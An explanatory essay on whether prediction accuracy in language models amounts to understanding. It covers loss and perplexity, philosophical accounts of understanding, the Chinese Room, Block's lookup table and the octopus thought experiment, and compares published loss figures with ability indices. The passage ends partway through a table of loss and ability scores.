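# Testing whether AI systems understand: prediction accuracy and comprehension

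## What it means to say that a machine understands

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott gives the example that a model of English should assign a higher probability to "salt and pepper" than to "salt and computer". Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large models of this kind. Developers can measure precisely how well a model predicts text. Whether it understands the text is a separate question, and computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about it. Their disagreement is partly about what the models can do and partly about what the word "understand" means.

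### Next-token prediction and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given some text, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Researchers call this next-token prediction. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

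Early language models predicted the next word by counting how often words appeared in text. The simplest, the unigram model, uses only the overall frequency of each word, so it gives "the" a high probability even right after another "the". A bigram model also uses the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two. Current models are neural networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers and the rest of the network to improve the predictions.

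Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that score well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, instead writes that models gain their knowledge in pretraining and that post-training lets them access it.

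The standard measure of prediction is the loss. For a text with N tokens to predict,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

L is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, with the sign changed. A lower L is better. Perplexity is e to the power L.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token and start from "I", which leaves three tokens to predict. Suppose a model gives them these probabilities:

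| Text so far | Next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The last column adds up to 4.605, so the loss is 4.605 / 3 = 1.535 and the perplexity is about 4.64. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. A second model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.40, with the rest unchanged, would have a loss of 1.304 and a perplexity of 3.68. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.001 would add 6.9 to the sum for that token alone.

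Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and Pachocki (2026) treats them as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The "log-perplexity" that OpenAI published with that article is L. Any such figure applies only to the text it was measured on. OpenAI used a fixed dataset from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and held it out of training so that the models could not score well by memorising it. A model's loss on computer code is a poor guide to its loss on novels. The figure also applies only to the base model, since, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning.

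The formula for prediction loss doesn't refer to meaning or truth. It scores a model on the probability it assigned to the token the author wrote, even if what the author wrote is false. Achieving a low loss might still require understanding, or produce it, but showing this takes an argument or an experiment, and either one needs some account of what understanding is.

### Accounts of understanding

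Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are related, but they soon disagree about what else it involves. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, sets out the different views without choosing one, so that people who argue about machines can tell which question they are arguing about.

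The question of whether a machine understands has the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it may or may not understand. Both need specifying. S might be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or even the model together with the person who prompts it step by step. T might be English syntax, the meanings of words, or a patient in therapy. Evidence about one pairing does not automatically apply to another, and the claim that "AI understands language" covers many pairings without distinguishing them.

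Chen and colleagues then describe two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for different fall times. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so it predicts a fall of 19.6 metres in two seconds. On the same assessment, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION can score lower because its formula leaves out air friction, which affected the distances recorded in LOOK-UP's table.

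Two scientists could accept all of this and still disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Chen and colleagues call them Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, believing that the score is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode sees the score as indirect evidence and chooses EQUATION for its internal structure.

Dr Decode holds a model-based account, in which understanding a subject means having the right internal representation of it. EQUATION contains an explicit statement of how distance depends on time, which implies that doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP contains pairs of numbers in which that relationship is at best implicit. On this account, EQUATION would count as understanding more than LOOK-UP even if both gave identical answers to every test question.

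AI researchers with this outlook often look for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and affects what the system does. The second condition matters. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Model-based accounts also have to specify which internal properties count, and the techniques for detecting those properties work only under limited conditions and can mislead. Another dispute is over whether understanding has to be accurate. EQUATION's formula is an idealisation and is strictly false for any object falling through air. Some philosophers think that such idealisations can be part of understanding, while others reply that only the true part of them helps.

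On an ability-based account, understanding is what a system can do across a range of cases. Its precursors include Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use, and the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. This account favours LOOK-UP, which has the higher score, if the assessment covers every case that matters.

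But suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has nothing to return. An ability-based account that counts performance on new cases therefore also ranks EQUATION higher, without examining how either system works internally. A rule that averages neighbouring entries would let LOOK-UP give a tolerable answer of roughly 32 metres, but the patched system would still fail past the last row of the table. How well a system performs on new cases thus depends on how new they are. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that an AI system's success on unseen questions from the same source as its training data shows some generalisation, but not necessarily the ability to cope with questions of a different kind.

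Ability-based accounts make it hard to decide how much understanding to credit a system with. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? A skydiver settles to a steady speed, but the formula predicts that she will keep accelerating all the way to the ground. More tests can narrow the claim, but no finite set of tests covers every case it applies to. This is one reason people who care only about abilities may still want to look inside the system.

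Either account can include a further requirement about causal history, that the representation or the ability must have come from the thing understood. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with another, very similar Alex would have left the system in the same internal state, yet it seems natural to say that it understands the Alex it has talked to and not the stranger. Some philosophers argue that language models can meet this requirement because a model's word "strawberry" connects to strawberries through the people who wrote its training text. Critics require direct contact through senses and action, or an intention to communicate. In the falling-object example, a LOOK-UP built from real measurements has a clear causal link to real falls, though perhaps only enough to support a narrow claim about those falls and not one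 about gravity.

The other optional requirement is experience. In an example Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love, even if she knows the word. This requirement does not distinguish EQUATION from LOOK-UP, and there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. It is most appealing when the thing to be understood is another person's grief or fear.

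Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether performance constitutes understanding or is evidence of it, a distinction that matters for every test of a language model. On an ability-based account, good performance over the right range of cases is understanding, while on a model-based account, performance is only ever evidence about what is inside the system. In practice, even researchers who work only with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) tend to treat the score as evidence, because their claims go beyond the system's ability to answer those particular questions.

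Evidence depends on background assumptions, which may not hold for a different kind of test-taker. Chen and colleagues give the example of the bar exam. A high score is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because in people such scores tend to go with relevant knowledge, experience and the ability to handle new cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but it had no experience of legal practice and might have lacked the general ability that the exam indicates in people. Inferring from its score that it understood the law therefore required separate support.

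In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) offer an explanation of why people make such inferences. They argue that we need to know whether a pilot or a doctor has robust competence, a stable ability to succeed across varied situations. Observing this directly is slow and difficult, so we look for signs of understanding and use it as a proxy. They take understanding to be a mental model of how a subject fits together. Some philosophers say instead that understanding is simply competence. Queloz and Beckmann disagree because competence is a property of behaviour, while understanding is a property of how a mind is organised. They therefore hold a model-based view of what understanding is, but their account of why people should care about it is close to the ability-based view.

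It also helps to decide what counts as understanding before seeing test results. Trott describes two positions that don't do this. Someone who holds that language models cannot understand by definition must conclude that any test a model passes is a bad one. Someone who holds that anything that behaves as if it understands does understand must say how many tests are enough, and any number looks arbitrary. Trott leans towards the second position, provided that theories of what understanding requires guide the choice of tests.

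### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long studied creatures that cannot explain themselves, and they distinguish what a creature does on a test from what it can do. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed", for example, even though they have learned the past tense. Whether machines can be said to know anything is disputed. For them, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

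A competent student may fail a test by panicking, and a student who lacks the competence may pass by cheating. A model that has memorised a giant table of sums is like the student who cheats. It may score perfectly on the sums in the table, but Millière and Rathkopf say it is not competent at addition because it cannot handle new ones. They would call a network competent if it had learned a general method, even one no human uses. A test's construct validity, which is how far it measures what its makers say it measures, depends largely on whether its results distinguish models that have memorised answers from models that have learned a general method.

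The same network can contain both memorised answers, as in LOOK-UP, and a general method, as in EQUATION. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which small networks learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised answers and later formed a general method. The memorised answers interfered with that method, and scores on new sums stayed low until further training removed those answers. During that period, a tester going by the scores would have taken the network for LOOK-UP when it already contained something like EQUATION.

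When a system has a skill but fails a test of it, like the panicking student, the cause is often a demand unrelated to that skill. False-belief tests, for example, measure whether someone can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model may fail such a test because it doesn't answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right ending a higher probability than the others. Limits on computation can also cause failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run its internal processing for more or fewer steps before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few steps, it preferred "jars". With more steps, the same model settled on "glow sticks".

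Comparisons with people are also complicated by differences in how people and models are tested. In one study, people did better than language models on long sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

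The linguist Roni Katzir argues that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models, because their behaviour directly reflects their competence, so a failure is a failure of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a way to separate the two, identifying competence with the information in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance with what it does in response to a prompt. By this definition, a model whose probabilities reliably favour grammatical sentences has grammatical competence even if it fails a direct question about grammar. The proposal makes competence measurable, at least for grammar. It is less clear that it works for a skill such as planning, which may show up only when a model acts over many steps.

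Queloz and Beckmann observe that people often take brittleness as a sign that a model lacks understanding. A brittle model succeeds in routine cases but fails erratically when those cases vary. The inference is reasonable if the variation doesn't change the other demands of the task. If the new version also requires an unfamiliar format or more computation, the failure could come from those demands or from a lack of understanding. But a defender of the model can't blame every failure on a hidden obstacle, because then no result would ever count against the claim that the model understands.

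Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies who drop their toys may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists gave babies a task that required only looking, they stared longer at objects floating unsupported than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which considerably strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

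## Arguments about whether good prediction requires understanding

Some researchers think no system could predict text very well without understanding what the text is about, while others think a system could answer perfectly and understand nothing. Most arguments on both sides rely on imagined cases, and two of the best known are decades older than today's language models.

### Sutskever's detective story

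Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known argument for the first view in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Sutskever imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and names the culprit. A reader who has followed the clues can predict that name better than one who has not. Sutskever concluded that a network's understanding of a text grows as it gets better at predicting such words.

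The loss falls with each step towards the solution. If the novel has eight suspects, a model that uses only the cast list gives each name a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08 on the culprit's name. If it rules out six suspects and gives the other two equal probability, the loss falls to 0.69. If it solves the case and gives the culprit a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

Sutskever's wider claim is that text is a "projection of the world". People write about events, motives and physical things, so some of the patterns in their writing come from patterns in what they describe. He argues that a network may begin with patterns of wording, but has to represent the process that produced the words to keep improving. He cites an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit whose activity tracked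 the sentiment of the review. Learning to predict characters well was enough to produce this unit, presumably because a review's sentiment helps predict which words come next.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, also dispute the claim that these systems only predict words. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had argued that when we ask a model for the capital of the Netherlands, we are really asking which word is statistically likely to come next. Van Dijk and colleagues accept that this describes the training task, but reply that networks trained on it come to represent the grammatical structure of sentences and relations between concepts without being explicitly trained to. They add that this reply doesn't require the networks to "really" understand anything.

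The detective story is weaker as an account of how any particular model makes its predictions. A model could lower its loss by favouring the least suspicious character, because detective novels often end that way, or by using a review in its training data that gives away the ending. The argument does show that understanding would help with prediction, and that without it, a model's consistent success at naming the culprit in unseen, unconventional novels would be hard to explain. Testing whether a model follows the clues requires an experiment, such as changing one clue to point to someone else and checking whether the predicted name changes.

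### Prediction as compression

Sutskever often puts the argument in terms of compression, which means storing the same data in less space. Good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the information in an event by how surprising it is, so an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. The loss is the average of this quantity, in different units.

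The sentence "I really like chocolate" shows how a model's predictions can be used to compress text. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model and both know that the sentence starts with "I". As before, the model gives the next three words probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability. She keeps the slice for "really", which is 0.10 wide. She divides that slice in the same way and keeps the part for "like", which is 0.05 wide, then divides again and keeps the part for "chocolate", which is 0.01 wide. She can send any number inside this last slice, and the receiver can recover all three words by running the model, drawing the same slices and seeing where the number falls.

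Identifying a slice 0.01 wide takes about −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits, or seven or eight in practice. Without a model, specifying three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 47 bits. A model that gave the words higher probabilities would produce a wider slice and so a shorter message.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. Among several possible continuations of a text, the one that adds the fewest bits to the compressed version is treated as the most probable. Queloz and Beckmann report that Grégoire Delétang and colleagues did this in 2024, using an ordinary file compressor as a crude predictive model to generate data, though the output was noisy.

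The mathematician Gregory Chaitin claimed that "comprehension is compression". For example, a long string that goes ABABAB can be replaced by the rule "repeat AB", while a random string has no description shorter than itself. Finding a shorter description means finding a pattern, and in Chaitin's view, finding the pattern is understanding. The standard example from science is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, three short statements that made much of a thick catalogue of observations unnecessary.

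A fair measure of compression has to include the size of the model. If D is the data and M is a model of it, M compresses D only if

length(M) + length(D given M) < length(D)

The second term on the left covers whatever the model fails to predict, and it is the only term that the loss measures. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, makes that term zero for its own data, but it is as long as the data, so it compresses nothing. EQUATION is one line long and leaves small errors to record. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee compression in the full sense. Even when a model does compress its data, the equivalence with prediction doesn't show which patterns it used, and Chaitin's claim holds only if those patterns are in the subject and not merely in the way someone wrote it down.

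### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Searle (1980) and predates all of this work on neural networks. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* responds to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about what normally happens in restaurants, and some researchers said the programs literally understood the story.

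Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside know that one batch is a story, another is a list of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

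Searle's argument applies to every program, however sophisticated. It would cover EQUATION as well as LOOK-UP, because both follow formal rules. It would also cover language models, because a person with enough time and paper could work through their arithmetic. Most people who hold a model-based account of understanding think the right internal structure is enough, but Searle thinks no structure is enough if all it does is manipulate symbols.

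The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

Defenders of a stronger version, the virtual mind reply, grant that neither the man nor the system as a whole understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes David Cole's form of it. Suppose someone outside asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" or "How tall are you?" The answers will come from a personality that the program defines, with its own memories and opinions, and will not describe Searle. The same program might also answer in Korean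 as a second person who denies knowing any Chinese. If running the program creates understanding, that understanding belongs to one of these characters. Critics such as Roger Penrose find it implausible that shuffling papers could produce a mind that the person shuffling them is unaware of. Cole's reply does not prove that such a mind exists, but it undermines Searle's inference from his own ignorance of Chinese that there is no understanding at all.

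Others agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but think that a computer in a robot, with cameras and limbs, could learn what words mean. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more symbols, which he would handle by following more rules. The same answer would apply to current models that take in images, since they also convert pictures into numbers.

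The Chinese Room is a good argument that fluent answers and understanding are different things. But Searle reaches the same verdict about every program, so no result from a language model could count for or against him, and his argument cannot help anyone decide which of two models understands more. He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought that whether other materials have the causal powers he attributed to brains was an empirical question about their physical make-up.

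### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made the narrower argument that intelligence is more than the capacity to give sensible replies. He accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, and he was an early supporter of the systems reply to Searle.

Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always makes sense, and store the list in a machine. To keep that side's replies consistent, they might write them as his Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C. It can continue like this for the whole hour, with replies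 as good as those the programmers wrote. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, and appears brilliant until someone finds out how he does it. In both cases, how the system produces its behaviour affects whether we call that behaviour intelligent.

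The obvious objection is that the machine could never exist. Block gives an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences then allows 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Some defenders of the behavioural view add the condition that the system must avoid this explosion in the number of cases. Block answers that this condition concerns how the system works inside, so adding it concedes his point.

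He is right about the concept, but the objection is a strong one when the question is about real models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is

50,000^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93

or about 10^94. Most of these are gibberish, so the fairer count uses only sensible text. On Block's figures, a large data centre could perhaps store every sensible 20-word sentence. But there are 10^30 pairs of such sentences, which is far beyond all the computer storage in the world. No real model can have a stored answer for every passage it might meet. If it predicts new text well, and the text really is new, it must be generalising in some way from what it has seen.

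That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because very simple systems also generalise. A trigram model needs at most 50,000^3 (about 10^14) entries, one for each sequence of three tokens, and most would be empty. With a rule for unseen combinations, it can assign a probability to each of the 10^94 sequences. It does this badly, and nobody thinks it understands the sequences. Between the trigram model and a system that follows the plot of a novel, there are many possible ways to generalise. The numbers rule out Block's machine but don't show which of the other methods a given model uses. Tests can help identify the method by using cases where different methods would give different answers.

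### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment specifically about models that learn from text alone. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it excels at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it can predict how each person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them, A, in place of the other.

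The octopus handles everyday conversation well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how it works on the other island. The octopus can reply that it's a great idea, because similar messages have received similar replies, but it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Later a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

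Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page or pulses in a cable, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. They argue that a system with access only to form has no way to learn meaning. Van Dijk and colleagues discuss a similar argument from Yonatan Bisk and co-authors, who point out that children can't learn a language just by listening to the radio.

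The best reply is that text contains more information about the world than the story suggests. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever gives the example of colour. Networks trained only on text could already tell that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that blue is closer to purple than to yellow. He thinks visual information gets into text slowly, so a learner may need a vast number of words to pick up what a few images would teach. A person hears perhaps one or two billion words in a lifetime, which is too few, so people need other sources too. A network can read trillions.

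The octopus has overheard only two people. If it had tapped every cable in the world, it would have come across many descriptions of bears, sticks and ropes. Today's chatbots do give usable advice about bears, so the story has not held up well as a prediction about what text-trained systems would be unable to say. The catapult is a harder case than the bear because A has just invented it. An experimenter can reproduce that situation by describing a new device and asking what would happen if one part were longer or missing.

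These results are consistent with Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. If understanding a word requires a connection to the thing itself that text cannot supply, then correct answers about colour do not show that a text-only model understands "red". Some accounts of understanding include this requirement about causal history, and a system cannot meet it by giving better answers. Experiments can establish how much of the structure of colours, places or machines a system recovers from text, but whether that is enough depends on the account of understanding.

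### What an average can hide

Sutskever's argument is about predicting one word at the end of a novel, but developers report the average loss over all the words. In a hypothetical example, a story is 1,000 tokens long, and predicting one token, the culprit's name, depends on having followed the plot. Model A gives that token a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1. Model B is slightly better on the other 999 tokens, so it could still have the lower average loss.

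| | Probability of the decisive token | Loss on that token | Average loss on the other 999 | Average loss on the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.000 | 1.998 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.990 | 1.990 |

B's failure on the decisive token makes its loss there higher than A's by ln 9, or about 2.2, which raises its average over 1,000 tokens by only 0.0022. An advantage of 0.01 on each of the other tokens lowers its average by almost 0.01, which more than offsets the failure. B would gain this small advantage by giving a token a probability of 0.202 where A gives 0.200, and a better grasp of punctuation or of the author's style could provide it. B therefore has the lower average loss, even though it has probably missed the point of the story.

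B's mistake about the culprit's name also doesn't carry over to the rest of the page. When researchers measure loss, they show the model the true text before each token, so once the name has appeared, B can use it like any other word. In some board games, a program that ignores the board still names a legal move almost every time, so high scores on individual steps can be just as uninformative there.

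A defender of Sutskever can reply that training text contains many decisive tokens, and that as a model runs out of easy gains in punctuation and style, more of the remaining improvement has to come from predicting those tokens better. This is a plausible account of training in the long run, but neither the argument nor a model's average loss shows how far that particular model has got. A researcher can test this by picking out the decisive tokens in advance and measuring the loss on those alone.

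### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann agree with Chaitin that understanding and compression are closely connected, but deny that they are the same. They compare two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's records of two decades of planetary observations. Kepler found three laws in the records, which describe the shape of the planets' orbits and how fast the planets move along them. With these laws, one can calculate a planet's path from a few numbers describing its orbit's shape and size. A stenographer could also shorten the records by abbreviating recurring terms, but nobody would learn anything about the planets from doing so.

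Kepler and the stenographer differ in what they can go on to predict. Kepler could work out where Venus would be on later days, whereas the stenographer can shorten other catalogues that use the same terms. Both have noticed a real pattern, but Kepler's is in the motion of the planets and the stenographer's is in how Brahe recorded it. Queloz and Beckmann treat file compressors the same way. A program that makes .zip files finds repeated strings and common symbols, so it is sensitive to some structure in the text, but not to the structure of what the text describes.

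They therefore ask what structure a language model's compression reflects, rather than whether the model "merely compresses". Counts of neighbouring words capture very little structure. A system that has learned English grammar has captured much deeper structure, though still only that of language. A system might also capture the structure of the things people write about. All of these lower the loss, and one model could contain all of them in different proportions for different subjects.

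This answer fits their view that people look for understanding as a proxy for robust competence. A rule that captures the subject itself should keep working when conditions change. It also leads them to a prediction about AI. In their framework, a person forming a mental model M is in effect trying to minimise

length(future data given M) + λ × length(M)

where λ is the weight that the person puts on simplicity. Human memory is limited, which already favours simple models. Queloz and Beckmann argue that social life adds to this. A doctor has to show a patient in a few sentences that she knows what she is doing, and a teacher has to get a whole subject across to students. People have therefore come to prize understanding that fits into a few principles.

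A network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to show or teach anyone anything. Queloz and Beckmann expect such training to produce what they call opaque understanding, in which a system predicts very well using a model too complicated for people to follow. They put large climate models in the same category. Their argument is about which pressures favour which kinds of model, and they don't measure the simplicity or accuracy of any network.

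Some results suggest that the contrast is less sharp in practice. Developers often add a penalty for large internal numbers during training, which works somewhat like the λ term. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also points to grokking, the clock-arithmetic networks' late switch to a general method. Such networks can end up with a compact rule that people can work out. But much of what people write about, unlike clock arithmetic, may have no compact rule to find.

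If opaque understanding is possible, asking a model to explain itself is a poor way to detect it, because a system could predict new cases reliably and be unable to state any principle behind its predictions. Queloz and Beckmann suggest several other signs, including the pattern of a system's mistakes. Someone who understands a subject tends to make mistakes that follow from their assumptions, whereas erratic mistakes suggest a lack of understanding. EQUATION's errors, for example, grow with the length of the fall, so a tester who saw only its answers could work out that it ignores air resistance.

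## Prediction loss compared with measured ability

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss figures for several generations of their models. Researchers can compare these figures with the models' test results to see whether models that predict better are also more able. Ability is usually measured with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. This index is only a proxy for understanding. It inherits any faults in the benchmarks, and on a model-based account even a perfect score would be indirect evidence. The comparison is still relevant to Sutskever's argument that a model has to understand more in order to predict better. If he is right, and understanding helps on tests, models with lower losses should generally score higher.

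### How an ability index works

Most of these comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who sat different exams. In its basic form, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

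score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2. A model with ability 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Another model, tested only on the hard one, scored 50%, so it must have ability 2. The method starts from a table of real scores, usually with many gaps, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit them.

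The published index reports these abilities on a different scale, on which recent leading models score well over 150. The formula determines the size of a point, so a rise from 130 to 140 is not necessarily the same amount of progress as a rise from 170 to 180. Anthropic calculates its own version, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models and proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. He thinks most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, so developers should track progress in compression. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists his practical reasons. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it does not saturate as benchmarks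 do when models approach full marks. It may also signal abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing loss from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.69 to 2.14 and raises the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token from 37% to 47%.

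That is a small change in prediction compared with the change in what the models can do. Averaging explains some of the difference, because it hides progress on a few decisive tokens. It also means that nobody can infer a model's abilities from its loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

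In OpenAI's record, loss fell as ability rose. But the record covers one company over four years in which computing power, training data and post-training also improved. The trend alone can't show how much of the ability came from better prediction, and the timing of the changes is more informative.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR now puts it at roughly four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

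Neither of the ability indices, ECI and METR's own, sped up in early 2026, as both should have if ability followed loss closely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration in ECI to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast. It notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Mowshowitz points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

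ECI's leading score can come from any company, while the loss record covers only OpenAI. But the mismatch also appears within OpenAI, whose models improved fastest on tests while their loss was hardly changing. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration in late 2025.

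### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with Anthropic's loss record and with ability scores for both companies' models. The figures below are Kaplan's, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss | Ability score (Anthropic's version of ECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
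| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

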